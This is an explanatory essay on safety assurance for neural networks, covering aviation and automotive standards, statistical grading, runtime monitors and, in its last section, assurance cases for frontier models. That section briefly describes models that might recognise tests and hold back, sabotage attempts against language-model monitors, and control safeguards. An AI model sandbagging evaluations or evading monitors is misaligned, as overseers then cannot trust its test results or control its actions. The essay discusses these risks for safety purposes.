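Aviation regulators are developing a similar process, which a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance. It covers all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and works on new data.

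Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. In work for EASA, researchers adapted the V into a W. The middle peak represents an extra round of checks on the trained network, before engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

EASA does not think this is enough for the most critical functions. Its 2024 paper would at first allow no networks at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It would allow unsupervised learning, in which the data have no labels, only at a level meant for failures with minor effects. The paper also provides for extra measures against any risk that remains because nobody can fully understand a network's inner workings.

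These restrictions are sensible, but they also show that regulators trust this process much less than the one for conventional software, which they accept at every level. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that flowing requirements down through the design may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. It had published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow.

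ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project rather than a fixed list of steps. It concludes that AI has too many uses and is changing too fast for detailed requirements to make the remaining risk acceptably low. The specification extends the two existing car safety standards to AI and covers data, testing, monitoring on the road and approval after retraining.

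A developer under IEC 61508 can claim to have met a target by meeting all the standard's requirements. The car specification has no such rule, so more depends on the assessor's judgement. In this respect it is closer to vaccine regulation, where a regulator approves one way of making one product and wants evidence that each step matters.

Vaccine and drug makers have learned from long experience, including failures, which production steps matter. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells, replaced one stabilising ingredient with another. Some patients then developed antibodies that shut down their own red-cell production, and investigators still disagree about the mechanism. Network developers have far less experience. Before 2025, few of them would have thought to check whether fine-tuning a model on a small set of insecure code had made it hostile.

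### Grading by measurement

Builders can look up the strength of a roof joist even though nobody designed its grain. In the European grade C24, about 95% of boards should withstand a bending stress of at least 24 newtons per square millimetre. Testing a board's strength directly would break it, so a machine measures each board's stiffness by bending it slightly or making it vibrate. Laboratories have broken many thousands of boards to establish how stiffness relates to strength.

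The statistics are the same as for any test without failures. If 59 boards drawn at random all withstand a certain load, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such boards would, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 5% failure rate would be unacceptable for brakes, but timber engineers can accept it because they add a safety factor and neighbouring joists share the load.

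The calculation works only if the tested boards represent those on sale. Graders sample the regions, sizes and qualities that the grade will cover, and test each board with its worst-looking part where the bending is greatest. They know what to look for because knots and sloping grain weaken wood for physical reasons that also apply to next year's trees.

Even so, the population can change. In the American South, inspectors test a sample of pine boards every year. In 2010 the results suggested that the wood had become weaker, perhaps because more of it came from young, fast-growing plantation trees. Laboratories broke thousands of boards to check, and lower design values for most southern pine took effect in June 2013.

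### Whether a test set is a representative sample

A sawmill can sample boards from its own stock. The makers of a pedestrian detector want to know about future encounters but can sample only past ones, in places where their cars have driven. They also do not know which features of an encounter predict failure, as knots predict weakness in a board. Inspectors who had never heard of knots might still draw a fair sample by choosing boards at random, but they would not know when boards from a new forest had more knots. The detector's makers have the same problem when they move to a city where more people cross between junctions.

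*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reaches similar conclusions about trained components in general. It treats the training examples as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every input. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two examples should get an answer between theirs. Physics supports this kind of assumption for a bending board, but a small difference between images can matter a great deal, and some networks interpolate badly.

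The committee wants engineers to set a separate accuracy target for each scenario in the operating range, such as turning right across a crosswalk, instead of relying on one average for all conditions. Engineers would collect enough data to meet each target, and the targets would be stricter where errors do more harm. Ordinary training works against this because a network can lower its average penalty by doing well on common cases, even if it does badly on rare ones.

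Testers would also look for accidental correlations. In the committee's example, a network that distinguished bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Changing the backgrounds of test images can expose such a shortcut, as editing out the stripes would for the crosswalk detector. Changing the backgrounds in the training images can stop the network from learning the shortcut.

The sawmill also measures each board before anyone relies on it. The counterpart for a network is a confidence figure for each image. The committee wants these figures to be calibrated, so that they match how often the network is right. But calibration depends on what the car meets. In a city where few people cross away from crosswalks, an output of 0.2 from the crosswalk detector may mean a person is unlikely to be there. In another city, the same output may quite often come from a real pedestrian.

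A novelty detector is meant to flag images unlike any in training. It compares the network's internal representation of an image with its representations of familiar ones. The committee calls deep networks "lazy", meaning they learn only the features their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in a feature that never varied in training, the network may represent it as something ordinary, and the detector then won't flag it.

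Engineers can hold back some unusual objects to test the alarm, but the result is valid only if those objects resemble the unexpected ones the system will meet later. The committee points out that nobody can check this before deployment, so it wants developers to keep collecting new cases afterward and retrain the system on them, much as the pine inspectors keep testing new boards. Overall, it finds that trained components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events.

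The car has one equivalent of a timber engineer's safety factor, which is to slow down when the network cannot identify something ahead. Slowing down gives the network more images and the brakes more time. The committee recommends this kind of caution, but it works only if the network's output shows when an identification is uncertain.

### Putting a safeguard around the network

A heat sensor on an electric motor cuts the power when the motor overheats, whatever the cause. If a neural network controlled the motor's speed, the sensor would protect the motor just as well, and nobody would need to know why the network had set the speed too high.

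F-16 fighters have a safeguard around a component that nobody designed, the pilot, who can lose consciousness in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It has saved more than ten pilots since the US Air Force introduced it in 2014.

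Both are runtime monitors, which check a system while it is working and switch to a simple fallback when a check fails. Suppose a network steers a warehouse cart at 2 metres per second. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and a short program applies the brakes when the cart has only just enough room to stop. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the cart needs

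0.2 × 2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.4 metres

If the scanner takes ten readings a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres between readings, so the program should brake at 2.6 metres.

This arrangement makes the network much easier to test. Suppose the network steers towards someone once in 100 hours on average, and the monitor fails on one in 10,000 of those occasions. The cart then hits someone about once in a million hours. Testers can measure the network's error rate in a few thousand hours, but they could never test the network alone to one error in a million hours. The monitor consists of a scanner, a comparison and a brake, so conventional methods can support the estimate of its failure rate. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network makes a mistake, so the network and the monitor should not share a sensor.

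A monitor needs a condition that simple equipment can check and a fallback that is safe when the condition is not met. It also has to trigger the fallback while the fallback can still work. Stopping is a workable fallback for a warehouse cart, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

### When there is nothing to check

A simple program can reject some wrong detections, such as a pedestrian four metres tall. It can also flag when someone disappears from one image to the next, though Hawkins and colleagues suggest ignoring gaps that last only a few images. But when the crosswalk detector never finds the woman crossing between two junctions, the program has no detection to check. It would have to detect pedestrians itself to find out whether the road is empty.

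SMIRK, the emergency brake in the AMLAS example, has a second network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar, and the car then does not brake automatically. This helps prevent needless braking for strange objects, but it cannot help a pedestrian the detector missed. The second network is also a trained network, like the detector.

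A better approach is to check something simpler. Radar or a laser scanner can detect a solid object in the way without identifying it. Ladkin recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that in the Tempe crash, the car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds. A monitor that braked for any solid object in the car's path would not have needed to classify her.

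Such a monitor works well in a warehouse, where a cart can stop for a cardboard box without much harm. On a road it would brake for a drifting plastic bag or a signpost on a bend, and another driver might run into the back of the car. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor more selective, but each refinement brings the monitor closer to doing the task they gave to the network because they could not program it.

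A similar difficulty affects monitors that check whether a car is within its operating limits. A light sensor can detect dusk without a neural network, but a car may need a trained camera system to recognise fog. The National Academies committee warns that such a check makes its own errors, which could threaten the car's safety.

### How ISO and IEC classify AI

How much assurance a network needs depends on what the rest of the system lets it do. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function.

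| Usage level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make its decisions | A detector that triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but does not make its decisions | A network that looks for wear in the brakes |
| B1, B2 | Helps people develop the system and is absent from the finished product; in B1 it can make decisions automatically | A language model that drafts code for the interlock |
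| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it | A network that steers the cart, and so determines how often the monitor has to act |
| D | Lies outside the safety function, with enough separation that it cannot affect it | A network that recommends music in the car |

The cart's engineers moved the steering network from A1 to C by adding the monitor. The network's mistakes still matter because the monitor has to respond to them, but the engineers now mainly have to prove the safety of equipment that conventional methods can assess.

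The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. For class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. This is most likely when engineers know the scientific relationship behind the model, as they might for a formula that estimates a motor's temperature from its current. For class II, the standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify other methods to establish the properties they need. For class III, nobody knows of adequate methods. Whether a pedestrian detector belongs in class II or III depends on whether an assessor trusts processes such as AMLAS, so the classification doesn't settle the disagreement about those processes.

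The report contains no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a more formal successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page, which lists no later stage. The delay matters because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows class II software only in combination with this specification.

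### Ladkin's objection

TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which contains information, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an answer. In a pedestrian detector, the weights are part of the model, and the program that does the multiplications is the algorithm. In a passage Ladkin quotes, TR 5469 argues that existing safety principles can "often" cover the algorithm, because it contains little knowledge of the application's purpose. That is reasonable for the detector, and the draft railway amendment treats the conventional code around a network the same way.

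Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control when some of the control surfaces no longer worked. Sensors supplied a description of the aircraft's state, and the network helped determine the commands to the control surfaces and could adjust itself in flight. Ladkin treats the description of the aircraft's state as the model, which leaves the controller as the algorithm. But this controller is a neural network that contains everything the system has learned about flying the aircraft, and a wrong command from it could cause a crash, so nobody could assure it the way they would a software library.

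A defender of TR 5469 could instead count the controller's weights as part of the model and only the code that runs them as the algorithm. This largely answers the objection for a controller with fixed weights, but less so for one that learns in flight, because error-free code can still adjust the weights until the aircraft becomes unstable. The report's introduction warns that continued learning takes a system's behaviour further and further from what engineers tested.

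The report also leaves the boundary unclear. It defines an AI model very broadly, as a representation of a system, process or data, and its list of terms has no entry for "algorithm". Two assessors could therefore divide the same controller differently and reach different conclusions about which parts need new methods. However they divide it, Ladkin is right that a safeguard has to act between the controller and the control surfaces.

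### What IEC 61508 advises against

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction. People sometimes cite the standard as a general ban on AI, usually because of this advice, but Braband and Schäbe read it narrowly.

The standard's wording supports their reading. Its description of the technique mentions rules derived from the specification, which sounds more like the expert systems of the 1980s than a trained network. "Not recommended" also doesn't mean "forbidden", since developers may use the technique if they explain their reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

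This entry therefore doesn't settle whether a network may be used to detect pedestrians. The larger obstacle is still that a network lacks an explicit specification and reviewable code. TR 5469 adds that some other safety standards explicitly forbid AI. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes a gap between the methods for building AI and those in conventional standards, and concludes that developers will have to fill it with alternative safety arguments.

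### Assurance cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write arguments of this kind. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four that a company could use: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe.

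The argument from inability is a form of grading by measurement. Testers give a model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and try hard to get its best performance. If it still fails by a wide margin, the company can argue that users couldn't do much harm with it either. This argument becomes unavailable as models improve, and a company can hardly make it about cyberattacks after its models have broken into real organisations during tests. Failure is also weak evidence if a model can recognise a test and hold back.

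The argument from control relies on safeguards around the model, such as limiting which files and websites it can reach, keeping records of what it does, and requiring a person to approve certain actions. Some of these safeguards are conventional. For example, a computer without an internet connection cannot send stolen code over the internet, whatever the model attempts. But a model that writes software needs access to a great deal of code, and no simple program can tell whether a change to that code hides a weakness. Companies therefore use other language models as monitors. Testers can measure how well a monitor works by having people or models attempt sabotage, but the result depends on how inventive those attackers are. The monitor is also a trained network, so it lacks the short, readable logic of the cart's brake.

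Process control contributes least, because nobody has made the same frontier model many times and tracked the results, as vaccine makers do with batches, and developers change their methods from one model to the next. AMLAS requires data that represent the intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Companies can still draw weaker conclusions from training, such as that nothing in it seems likely to have rewarded a particular harmful goal.

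Anthropic combined several of these arguments in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, based on tests that had found no consistent dangerous goals, limits on the model's ability to hide what it was doing, and the company's own monitoring and security. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall judgement, though not with all of the reasoning. Outside review is useful, but this one covered an argument about one model at one time, and each of the argument's main supports weakens as models grow more capable.

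An organization with a narrow use for a model can often find better substitutes for knowledge of its design. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records also has a separate list of each patient's allergies in those records. A short program can compare that list with every summary and print the list at the top of the page if the summary leaves an allergy out. The program needs no information about the model, so the hospital can keep using it when the developer releases a new version. The hospital has no similar program to catch a summary that mentions every fact but makes a serious symptom sound minor, so a doctor still has to read the record.
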